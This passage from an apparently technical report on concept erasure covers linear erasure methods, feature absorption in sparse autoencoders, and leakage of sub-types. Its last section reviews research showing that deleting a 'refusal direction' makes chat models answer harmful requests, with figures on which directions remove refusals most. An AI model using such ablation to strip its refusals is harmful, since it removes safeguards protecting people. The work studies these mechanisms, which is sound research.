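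If this account is right, projecting out $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ should remove the same amount from every animal word. It should also leave $m$ and $b$ intact, so the model can still distinguish mammals from birds. That suits someone who wants to preserve the distinctions between children, but a classifier that detects $m$ can still infer that the word refers to an animal. Similarly, if gunfights and riots share a violent core, deleting the core leaves the part specific to gunfights, and an image generator may need only that part to draw a gun. All of this assumes that the engineer has found $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ itself. A difference in means for the label "animal" can also include some of $m$ and $b$, depending on how common each kind of animal is in the data.

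Park and colleagues tested the account with WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and the small language model Gemma 2B. They added a vector for animals as opposed to plants and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words. The change averaged 5.13 for plant–animal pairs but only −0.06 for mammal–reptile pairs. The mammal–reptile changes had a standard deviation of 1.22, and a change of that size multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. The distinction between mammals and reptiles was therefore preserved on average, but not for every pair of words.

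They also found that the parent vectors were nearly perpendicular to the parts specific to their children. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this happens almost everywhere. It found similar patterns for opposite emotions, for random categories like the one with the toaster, and even for word vectors that had never been trained. One reason is that whitening makes the word vectors as close to perpendicular as possible. Suppose three words have perpendicular unit vectors, and someone invents a parent category for them. The parent's vector is the average, $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the part specific to the first word is $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$. Their inner product is zero, whatever the words mean.

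Park replied to an earlier version of this criticism by pointing to new control experiments. In one, the researchers kept the structure of the categories but shuffled the word vectors. The perpendicular pattern persisted, so part of the critics' argument was right. Because a child's words are also its parent's words, the overlap alone can produce the pattern. The researchers then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample no longer lay entirely within the parent's. This time the pattern disappeared for the shuffled vectors, with cosines of around −0.2, but remained for the real ones. Park also recalculated the vectors for joy and sadness and found a cosine of 0.22. The account allows a positive cosine even between opposites, since both are emotions and so share a parent.

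*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) later suggested a simpler origin for the pattern. Words close together in WordNet also tend to occur together in text, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet. Vectors that Nava and Wyart built from this rule alone reproduced the nearly perpendicular parts, although even these idealised vectors were not exactly perpendicular. The pattern therefore does not show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. For erasure, the origin matters less than the geometry, because an edit acts on the vectors however they arose.

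Nava and Wyart also proved that the directions in such vectors, ordered from most to least variation, separate broad branches before finer ones. In their example, animals split from plants before birds split from fish. They found this order in simple word vectors and in Gemma's vectors for output words. If the sub-types of violence follow the same pattern, an edit that deletes only the few directions with the most variation could remove the broad distinction and leave the finer ones.

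All of this concerns word vectors at the model's output. Sakata and colleagues studied the middle layers, where they found that category information occupied about 150–250 of several thousand dimensions. That figure covers many categories at once, so we can't infer from it how many dimensions a single concept needs.

### Features that need more than one dimension

A heterogeneous concept groups several features under one label. A single feature can also need several dimensions, and that is a different situation. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined the difference. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two simpler features in either of these ways:

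- The two parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be separate features that together give a location.
- The two parts are never active at the same time, and one of them has fewer dimensions than the whole. Breeds of dog might work this way, with one direction for each breed.

If no rotation and shift does either, the feature is irreducible. By this standard, "violence" would be reducible if each kind had its own direction and no picture contained more than one kind.

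Engels and colleagues found irreducible features using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They clustered the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity and examined the part of the representation that each cluster described. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster, and the months did in another.

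Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Moving the day to another position on the circle and replacing the rest of the representation with its average changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer, as long as they intervened in an early layer.

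Deleting one direction cannot remove such a feature. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, starting at the right-hand edge, deleting the horizontal coordinate leaves heights of 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78. These are all different, so the height still identifies every day, and an edit has to delete the whole plane. Deleting only one direction might remove the distinction between weekdays and other words, because the clusters also had a direction for how strongly the feature was present.

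Splitting a feature into independent parts can also help detect conflated concepts when the second label is missing. Engels and colleagues rotate a two-dimensional feature and look for the angle at which its coordinates share the least information. If the feature combines two separate concepts, there should be an angle at which each coordinate represents one of them. However, concepts that are correlated in the data still share information after any rotation, so the engineer would need data in which they vary independently. The test also considers only perpendicular axes, so it can fail to separate two independent concepts whose directions are not perpendicular.

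Irreducible features may be rare. Besides the circles for days and months, Engels and colleagues report only one interpretable circle, for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They do not know whether few such features exist or whether their method, which examined only two dimensions at a time, missed others.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to heterogeneous concepts, because they might provide one feature for violence in general and another for each sub-type. But the features they learn depend partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, where the property "starts with L" had split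 into one feature for capital L and another for small l. Splitting does little harm if the engineer finds all the resulting features.

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome pattern, which they named feature absorption. A feature that appears to represent a general property is inactive in some cases where the property is present, because a more specific feature represents the property in those cases. For example, one autoencoder had a feature that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth of the general feature's alignment with a linear probe for "starts with S", but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the property.

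They confirmed this by asking the model for the first letter of "short". Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the answer. But when they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, setting what remained to zero no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature therefore contained the information about the letter S.

Absorption results from the training objective. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct each representation accurately while keeping the total strength of its active features low. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be perpendicular unit vectors representing a general property and a specific one that never occurs without it. A specific example then has the representation $u_0+u_1$. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second feature instead points along $(u_0+u_1)/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct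 the example alone at a strength of about 1.41. This lowers the total strength without making the reconstruction worse, so training favours absorption. In a small simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the autoencoder recovered four properties perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the feature for the more specific property absorbed the general one.

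Suppose an engineer erases the general property by setting its feature to zero. An ordinary example has the representation $u_0$ and activates the feature, so the edit removes $u_0$. A specific example has the representation $u_0+u_1$, but the feature is already at zero, so the edit changes nothing and all of $u_0$ remains as part of the other feature's direction. If a feature for riots had absorbed "violence", deleting the "violence" feature would leave the representations of riots unchanged. Deleting the riot feature too would remove the violence, along with everything else that feature represents about riots.

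In this example, the gap comes from the autoencoder. The network's representation of the specific example still contains $u_0$, and projecting out $u_0$ directly would remove it from both kinds of example. An engineer can therefore check for absorption by looking for examples that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which the general feature is inactive. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption this way, but also required one specific feature to have a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features, and they consider their measure an underestimate.

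A second weakness of erasure with autoencoders is that different concepts often share features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the 80 most active features for each of four parts of speech. About 18% were common to all four, compared with 38% for the model's original neurons. When they erased a concept by setting whole features to zero, the autoencoder did better than the original neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each feature according to how typical its current strength was of the target concept, it did better in 38. Gentler suppression helps when several concepts share a feature, but it has no effect on an inactive feature. Erasing the concept in an absorbed case would still require suppressing the specific feature, along with that feature's other content.

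## Why one direction can leave sub-types behind

An edit can give violent and peaceful pictures the same average representation and still leave bloodshed, gunfights and riots each easy to detect. This follows from how averages work, so it applies to any network. The elementary derivation below is this report's own, except for the condition for linear guardedness, which comes from *LEACE*.

### Residues that cancel out

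Let $w_s$ be the share of sub-type $s$ among the violent examples in the fitting data, so that the shares add up to one. The violent mean is the weighted average of the sub-type means, so the difference-in-means direction is the weighted average of the sub-types' shifts:

$$\delta=\sum_s w_s\,\delta_s .$$

An affine edit $x'=Ax+b$ adds the same constant $b$ to every mean, so it turns each shift $\delta_s$ into $\delta_s'=A\delta_s$. This new vector is the sub-type's residue. The edit guards the label "violence" exactly when $A\delta=0$, which means

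$$\sum_s w_s\,\delta_s'=0 .$$

The residues must average to zero, but each one can be nonzero. For example, the shift for gunfights can stay large as long as the shifts for bloodshed and riots balance it.

The same theorem applies to gunfights and non-violent pictures alone. Their means differ by the gunfight residue, so if that residue is not zero, some linear probe can distinguish the two groups better than a constant guess. An edit that deletes only the direction of $\delta$ leaves a residue for every sub-type whose shift is not parallel to $\delta$. If the shifts are linearly independent, none of them is parallel to their average, so every sub-type stays detectable.

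A retrained linear probe can recover the same information whichever edit is used to delete a given direction. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that if two projections delete the same direction, linear classifiers trained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided the loss has a single best solution and no penalty on large weights. This is because an invertible linear map connects the two edited representations, so training can compensate for any difference between them. Orthogonal projection and LEACE both delete $\delta$, as does the paper's new method, which also preserves the representation's covariance with a chosen task label. The three edits can leave residues of different lengths, but a retrained linear probe detects them equally well. The later layers of a frozen network do not retrain,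 however, so the choice of edit can still affect how strongly the network responds to a residue.

### How much of each sub-type survives

For orthogonal projection, the length of a residue depends only on the angle between the sub-type's shift and the average shift:

$$\frac{\|\delta_s'\|^2}{\|\delta_s\|^2}=1-\cos^2(\delta_s,\delta).$$

Suppose that the shifts are perpendicular and all have length one. The inner product of $\delta_s$ and $\delta$ is then $w_s$, and the squared residue is

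$$\|\delta_s'\|^2=1-\frac{w_s^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

The table gives the share of its length that each shift keeps, for three different mixes of fitting data.

| Shares of bloodshed, gunfights, riots | Bloodshed keeps | Gunfights keep | Riots keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 58% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 17% | 99% | 99% |

When the fitting data has the most uneven mix, the edit removes most of the bloodshed sub-type and almost none of the others. Balancing the data spreads the residue more evenly across the sub-types but does not reduce the total squared residue. That total is 2 in every row because deleting one direction removes one unit of squared length in total from the three perpendicular unit vectors.

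A probe can detect a residue more easily when the residue is long relative to the spread of the examples. A common measure of detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. Suppose the examples in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one in every direction, and each sub-type's shift has length 3. Before the edit, the best linear probe for any sub-type has an AUROC of 0.98. After an edit fitted to the 80–10–10 mix, the AUROC falls to 0.64 for bloodshed but remains at 0.98 for gunfights and riots. If the edit is fitted to equal shares instead, the AUROC falls only to 0.96 for all three.

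The guarantee for the coarse label also depends on the mix of sub-types. Suppose an engineer fits the projection to the 80–10–10 data, and the model is then used on data where the three kinds of violence are equally common. The residues no longer cancel, and the distance between the violent and non-violent means is 70% of what it would be without the edit. A linear probe can therefore detect the coarse label "violence" again.

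Most real sub-types probably share something, so their shifts are not perpendicular. If there are $K$ sub-types with equal shares, shifts of length one, and the same cosine $c$ between every pair of shifts, the squared residue of each is

$$\|\delta_s'\|^2=\frac{(K-1)(1-c)}{K}.$$

With three sub-types, projecting out $\delta$ leaves each shift with 58% of its length at a cosine of 0.5, 26% at 0.9 and 8% at 0.99. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to the earlier shared-core example, where each shift was the sum of a common vector and an equally long vector of its own. In that case, the projection removes the whole core and leaves only the difference between each sub-type and the average of all three. The same formulas hold for LEACE with lengths and cosines measured after whitening, because LEACE is an orthogonal projection in those coordinates.

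### Recovering the concept through its sub-types

An attacker can also use the residues to recover the coarse label. In the example with perpendicular shifts and equal shares, the three residues point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the non-violent mean lies at its centre. No single line separates the centre from all three corners, so a linear probe for "violence" fails. But an attacker can train a classifier with four labels (bloodshed, gunfights, riots and none) that gives each example the label with the highest linear score. This classifier can separate each corner from the centre with a different line. The attacker can then recover the erased label by counting any of the first three answers as "violent".

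Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, gave an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, arranged so that no linear predictor can identify the concept. A four-class linear classifier can still identify the quadrant, which determines the concept. They proved more generally that such a classifier can recover a concept guarded in this way almost completely if the space divides into suitable regions, each containing only one value of the concept. If the classifier has only two classes, its predictions cannot leak the concept, under some simplifying assumptions.

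Real data rarely divide so neatly, so the theorem shows only what can happen. It still weakens the earlier advice to pass edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. In a language model, that layer is a linear classifier with many classes, which together make up the whole vocabulary.

### A second label that cuts across the first

He and colleagues studied a similar cancellation in embeddings. In their hospital example, let $y$ be the task label (pneumothorax) and $z$ the label to erase (chest tube). Patients with the same value of $y$ form a stratum. The covariance that LEACE sets to zero then splits into three parts:

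$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of patients with pneumothorax. The vectors $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the covariances between the representation and the tube label among patients without and with pneumothorax. In these two groups, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the shares of patients with a tube, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the mean representations. The first two terms contain the information the representation gives about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, which He and colleagues call conditional leakage. The last term arises because patients with pneumothorax are more likely to have a tube, so the diagnosis alone is a good predictor of whether a patient has one.

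LEACE makes the sum zero, not each term. Marking quantities after the edit with a prime gives

$$(1-q)\,c_0'+q\,c_1'=-q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1'-m_0').$$

Suppose tubes are more common in one stratum, and the average edited embedding still differs between patients with and without pneumothorax. Then the right-hand side is not zero, so at least one stratum must contain linear information about tubes.

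Their first proposition states the same conflict for linear scores. Suppose that a score averages 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. In their data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, and 11% of images without one do. The score therefore averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so the score must either stop distinguishing the diagnoses on average or depend on the tube within a diagnosis. The second part of the proposition extends this to nonlinear scores. If the edited embeddings are statistically independent of the tube label but still contain information about an associated diagnosis, they must also contain some information about tubes within a diagnosis.

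Leakage can occur even when the diagnosis is not associated with tubes. A lemma by He and colleagues shows that LEACE removes a stratum's covariance with the label only if that covariance is zero or parallel to the one direction that LEACE deletes. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ point in different directions, at least one of them leaves a residue.

### How to measure conditional leakage

An ordinary AUROC for chest tubes mixes information from the diagnosis with other information about tubes. An attacker who knows only whether each patient has pneumothorax can rank patients by diagnosis and reach an AUROC of 0.886 without using the embeddings. He and colleagues call this score the imputation ceiling. An attack that beats it proves that the embeddings reveal more than the diagnosis, but they may do so even when an attack scores below it, because the edit may have hidden the diagnosis and left other information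 about tubes.

The conditional AUROC avoids this problem by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. For each diagnosis, it takes pairs of patients, one with a tube and one without, and measures how often the attacker gives the patient with the tube a higher score. It then averages the results, weighting each diagnosis by its number of pairs. An attacker that uses only the diagnosis gets a conditional AUROC of exactly 0.5.

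In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) used the accuracy of an attacker who sees only the task label as a baseline, which is similar to the imputation ceiling. When the task was to detect smiling in photographs of faces, their attacker identified the person's sex with 54.8% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the baseline. By He and colleagues' argument, this comparison alone cannot rule out leakage among the people who are smiling.

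### Faces

He and colleagues first needed many pairs of labels with different degrees of association. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". In each pair, one attribute was the task and the other was the label to erase. They chose 100 pairs before the main experiment, and 85 had enough photographs of every combination of the two attributes. Depending on the pair, the proportion of people with the task attribute differed by 0 to 0.684 between those with and without the erased attribute.

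He and colleagues computed 768-dimensional embeddings with four frozen image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. They fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained attackers on the edited embeddings of a second group and tested them on a third. The attackers were a logistic regression, which is linear, and a small neural network with two hidden layers. For the conditional test, each attacker also received the true task label. They reported the result from whichever attacker did better on separate validation data.

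On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and encoder, as the formula guarantees. But on new people, the conditional AUROC ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across encoders. With leakage measured as AUROC above 0.5, 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage from the unedited embeddings remained.

Most of this leakage was nonlinear. With CLIP embeddings, the linear attacker that knew the task label reached a conditional AUROC of only 0.579, although this rose to 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest association. The other encoders gave similar results. Without the task label, the linear attacker reached 0.538–0.554 and the neural network 0.863–0.903. The high headline figures therefore mainly confirm that LEACE does not stop nonlinear attackers, which it was not designed to do. The residue from the covariance formula can explain only the much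 smaller linear part, some of which is error from estimating the edit on a finite sample.

### Chest X-rays

The hospital data came from CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, in which experts marked pneumothoraces and chest tubes. Of these images, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a tube and 1,253 show both. He and colleagues split the data by patient and used RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, for the main test.

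After LEACE, the embeddings passed both common checks. The linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But within strata, the best attacker still reached a conditional AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 on the unedited embeddings. When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each stratum of the attacker's training data, its conditional AUROC rarely exceeded 0.578 by chance. The linear attacker's conditional AUROC fell much further than the neural network's, from 0.822 to 0.606.

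Even the figure of 0.606 partly reflects estimation error, because LEACE had to estimate its direction from a limited sample. In a later exploratory analysis, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that the hospital would release. The global guarantee then held exactly for those embeddings, but a linear attacker still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. This small effect is the paper's cleanest evidence of a linear residue in medical data.

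Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found much larger linear leakage in four other datasets. They trained a separate linear probe within each task class and scored it from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A probe trained on both classes together scored below 10 on this scale after LEACE in every dataset.

| Task | Erased concept | Within classes, before | Within classes, after LEACE |
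|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Land or water background | 86 | 72 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 99 | 95 |
| Whether a tweet mentioned another user | Dialect | 62 | 38 |
| Toxic or non-toxic comment | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 52 | 33 |

In the biographies, erasing gender across both professions left it almost as easy to detect as before among the surgeons and among the nurses. Two features of the experiment probably explain why this result is stronger than that of He and colleagues. The task and concept labels agreed in 88–95% of the training examples, much more closely than in most of the CelebA pairs. The probes could also use a different direction in each class, whereas He and colleagues' linear attacker had to use one direction for both strata.

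Nonlinear erasers do not clearly solve the problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduced Obliviator, which gradually removes nonlinear dependence on a concept and tracks how much usefulness the representation loses. When Pont and Garth applied it to the biographies, the within-class linear score was still 86, and a neural network trained on both classes together scored 93. Pont and Garth had chosen settings to preserve task accuracy once linear leakage was low, so a setting that favoured erasure over accuracy might have removed more.

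### Erasing within each stratum

Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), proposed by He and colleagues, removes the covariance between the representation and tubes within each diagnosis, but leaves the association between tubes and diagnosis alone. It uses the LEACE formula but projects out the whitened versions of both $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of the overall covariance, so it deletes up to two directions. On the fitting data, patients with and without a tube then have the same mean representation within each diagnosis. Across all patients, tubes can still be linearly predicted from whatever linear information about the diagnosis survives.

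The hospital needs both labels to fit the map, but it can then apply the same map to every embedding without knowing the patient's diagnosis. Eid and colleagues fitted a separate LEACE projection for each task label and updated the projections while training their encoder. At run time, their system has to predict the task label to choose a projection.

The table compares the two edits on the X-rays. All values are AUROCs.

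| Measurement | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within strata, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within strata, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube across all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused for the linear pneumothorax probe, and conditional leakage to the best attacker was about the same. TC-LEACE would look like the worse edit in a check across all patients, because that check counts the information implied by the diagnosis as leakage.

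As the first proposition predicts, LEACE mainly damaged the detection of treated pneumothoraces. To equalize the average scores of patients with and without a tube, it had to lower the scores of treated pneumothorax patients relative to untreated ones. The linear probe's AUROC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, while its AUROC for untreated pneumothoraces fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. With TC-LEACE, the AUROC was about 0.89 for treated pneumothoraces and 0.85 for untreated ones.

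TC-LEACE did not reduce linear leakage on new patients. The linear attacker did slightly better than after LEACE, but only among patients without pneumothorax, where TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the embeddings to be released, the linear attacker's score fell to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two strata. The formula therefore works as intended on the data used to fit it, and the weakness comes from having too few examples.

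On CelebA, the results did not confirm He and colleagues' prediction that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear probe's loss, averaged over all 85 pairs, on comparisons between people who differ in the erased attribute. The loss fell from 0.011–0.014 to 0.004–0.007, but after correction for 12 tests the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the threshold of 0.05. For the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions and there was hardly any association to preserve. The related prediction that TC-LEACE would not noticeably increase conditional leakage held for all four encoders.

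He and colleagues also tested an older defence that uses each image's tube label to subtract the average difference between images with and without a tube. It made matters worse. On RAD-DINO embeddings, a neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 before the subtraction to 0.944 after it. The subtraction leaves a trace of the label, as does the label-dependent version of LEACE described earlier.

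### From strata to sub-types

The strata in He et al. are diagnoses, and each includes patients with and without a tube, whereas every gunfight is violent and peaceful pictures belong to no sub-type of violence. Their experiments therefore do not measure how much of a sub-type survives when an engineer erases the broader concept. The same arithmetic applies in both cases, because the edit sets a weighted sum to zero and a linear probe for the pooled label checks only that sum.

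For chest tubes, no edit can satisfy both the global and the within-stratum conditions while keeping a linear signal for an associated diagnosis. This conflict, from the first proposition, does not arise with nested sub-types, because an edit that removes every sub-type's shift also removes the average shift. Guarding all the sub-types therefore guards "violence" as well. An edit that leaves a residue here has deleted too few directions, and deleting more can remove it.

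The two cases become the same if each sub-type has its own matched comparison set. Each sub-type and its comparison set then form a stratum with violent and non-violent examples, so the covariance formula applies directly. If violence is equally common in every stratum, the last term is zero, and the within-stratum covariances must cancel out.

Even perfect nonlinear erasure of "violence" would not necessarily hide its sub-types. It gives violent pictures as a whole the same distribution as peaceful ones, but each sub-type could still occupy its own region. Suppose gunfights make up 10% of violent pictures and all lie in a region that also contains 10% of the peaceful ones. A picture in that region is no more likely than any other to be violent, but any violent picture there is a gunfight.

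Direct evidence on nested sub-types is less precise. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained linear probes for separate categories of harmful question in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. It then deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe for the same category, which was still highly accurate. This might suggest that each category needs several directions, but the experiment cannot establish that. As in the first round of INLP, deleting a probe's direction can leave a concept easy to predict even if deleting one better-chosen direction would hide it.

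*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tested whether image generators still draw members of an erased category. The experimenters used several methods to erase broad categories such as "vehicle" and "food", then prompted the models with narrower terms and variations on them. For 8 of the 11 categories, these prompts evaded every method 80–100% of the time. After "vehicle" was erased, for example, models still drew bicycles. The derivation does not cover these methods, because they do not aim to equalise class means, and a prompt for a bicycle may depend very little on the model's representation of the word "vehicle". But the practical failure is similar, since every method would have passed a test that used only the word "food".

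## Behaviours with a shared core: refusal and other cases in language models

A probe can use any residue it detects, but a residue affects a model's behaviour only if later layers respond to it. If the shifts for all sub-types share a common part, and the behaviour depends mainly on that part, one direction could control the behaviour for every sub-type even if large residues remain. The most studied candidate for such a behaviour is refusal, in which a language model declines a request.

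In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted chat models' average representation of harmless requests from their average representation of harmful ones. Deleting the resulting direction made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues object that this work treated all harmful requests as one class. The earlier work also did not test whether the same direction covers refusals unrelated to harm.

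### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice the model is not qualified to give. Two concern the model's limits. One of these covers requests for something it cannot do, such as transcribing a recording, and the other covers questions asked as if it were a person with a body and a past. Two more concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinable answer. The last comes from a benchmark for over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful.

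They computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and averaged 0.55 over all 55 pairs. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and the over-refusal benchmark had a cosine of −0.06. The directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and policy and the other for the model's limits and unclear requests.

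Sampling noise cannot explain these differences. When the researchers repeatedly sampled prompts of a single kind, the resulting directions had an average cosine of at least 0.95. That figure is somewhat too high for the smallest kinds, because their samples must have shared many prompts, but it is still far above the cosines between kinds. Ten of the eleven directions also used the same pool of benign prompts for comparison, which tends to raise the cosines between kinds.

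By this measure, refusal is clearly heterogeneous. If all eleven shifts were equally long, the residue formula implies that deleting their average would leave 27% of the shift for one of the safety kinds, 80% for incomplete requests, and 82% for the over-refusal benchmark.

The directions had much more similar effects on behaviour. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 requests, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each group. Strongly adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the benign ones. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left both rates in Qwen close to the original 50%.

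Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob that makes refusal more or less likely. But when a model refuses nearly everything, the directions' effects can't differ much. At a moderate strength in Gemma, refusals of harmful requests still varied only from 91% to 99% across directions, while refusals of benign requests varied from 38% to 82%. The directions for safety and policy mostly saturated sooner than the others.

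The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction from questions that treat the model as a person always led to refusals that cited the model's own limits, while the direction from professional advice always led to refusals that cited safety. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason even with the first of these directions.

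### Why adding a direction transfers better than deleting it

A shared core can explain why different directions have similar effects when added. Suppose, as in the earlier example of mammals and birds, that each kind of refusal has the shift $\delta_s=c+p_s$, where the core $c$ and the specific parts $p_s$ are perpendicular and all have length one. Adding a vector of length $\alpha$ along any $\delta_s$ then adds a component of length $\alpha/\sqrt2$ along $c$. If refusal depends only on the core, all the directions increase refusal equally.

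Deletion is more demanding. If an engineer deletes the direction of $\delta_s$ from a different kind's shift, $c+p_t$, what remains is

$$(c+p_t)-\tfrac12(c+p_s)=\tfrac12c+p_t-\tfrac12p_s .$$

Deleting the direction of one kind leaves half of the core in the others. Deleting the average direction of all the kinds, $c+\bar p$, leaves $p_t-\bar p$, which contains none of the core. A direction from one kind can therefore induce refusal across all kinds, yet be too specific to remove it from all of them.

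Joad and colleagues tested this by deleting each direction and measuring how many requests the model stopped refusing. The requests came from all eleven kinds, and the model had refused all of them before the deletion. The table compares directions from a single kind with directions from an equal mix of all the kinds.

| Source of the deleted direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind, range | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
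| One kind, average | 19.7% | 22.4% | 2.4% |
| Equal mix, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Mix, as reported in the main text | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The much higher figures in the main text do not match the appendix's results for directions built from an equal mix of all eleven kinds, although the main text describes them that way. For Llama and Gemma, the figures match the best of five directions built from more selectively chosen prompts, and for Qwen, they match a direction built from a single safety dataset. The equal mix still did better on average than a single kind in all three models, as the calculation predicts, but by less than the main text suggests. Its results also varied widely between samples, from 16.8% to 63.8% in Qwen.

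A second discrepancy is in how well deleting a safety-derived direction removes refusals. In one experiment, deleting such a direction left refusal rates of 0–11% for hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice, and 11–49% for the four kinds about the model's limits and unclear requests. But in the comparison across all eleven kinds, the direction from the main safety dataset removed only 2–14% of refusals.

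The appendix contains a possible explanation: a second direction, built from different prompts in the same dataset, removed 61–87% of refusals. The safety experiment probably used this direction or a similar one, although Joad and colleagues do not specify which. If so, the choice of examples within a dataset can matter as much as the choice of sub-type, and one poorly performing direction is weak evidence that no single direction would work.

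Even the more effective direction removed some kinds of refusal more often than others. In Gemma, it removed 95.7% of refusals in the safety and policy cluster but only 25.0% in the other cluster, a gap that the pooled result of 75.8% does not show. No direction in the appendix removed more than 41% of Gemma's refusals in the other cluster.

### A shared core with a tail of specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the core directly. For each of the eleven kinds of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on benign requests that the model answered. They then compared the top 1,000 features from each ranking. In each of three Gemma autoencoders with 16,384 features, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. They call these shared features the core, and those that appear in only one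 or a few lists the tail.

That overlap probably exaggerates the size of the core. In one of these autoencoders, only about 91 features are active on a typical input, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refusals from answers. The boundary between core and tail also depends on how the autoencoder happens to split features.

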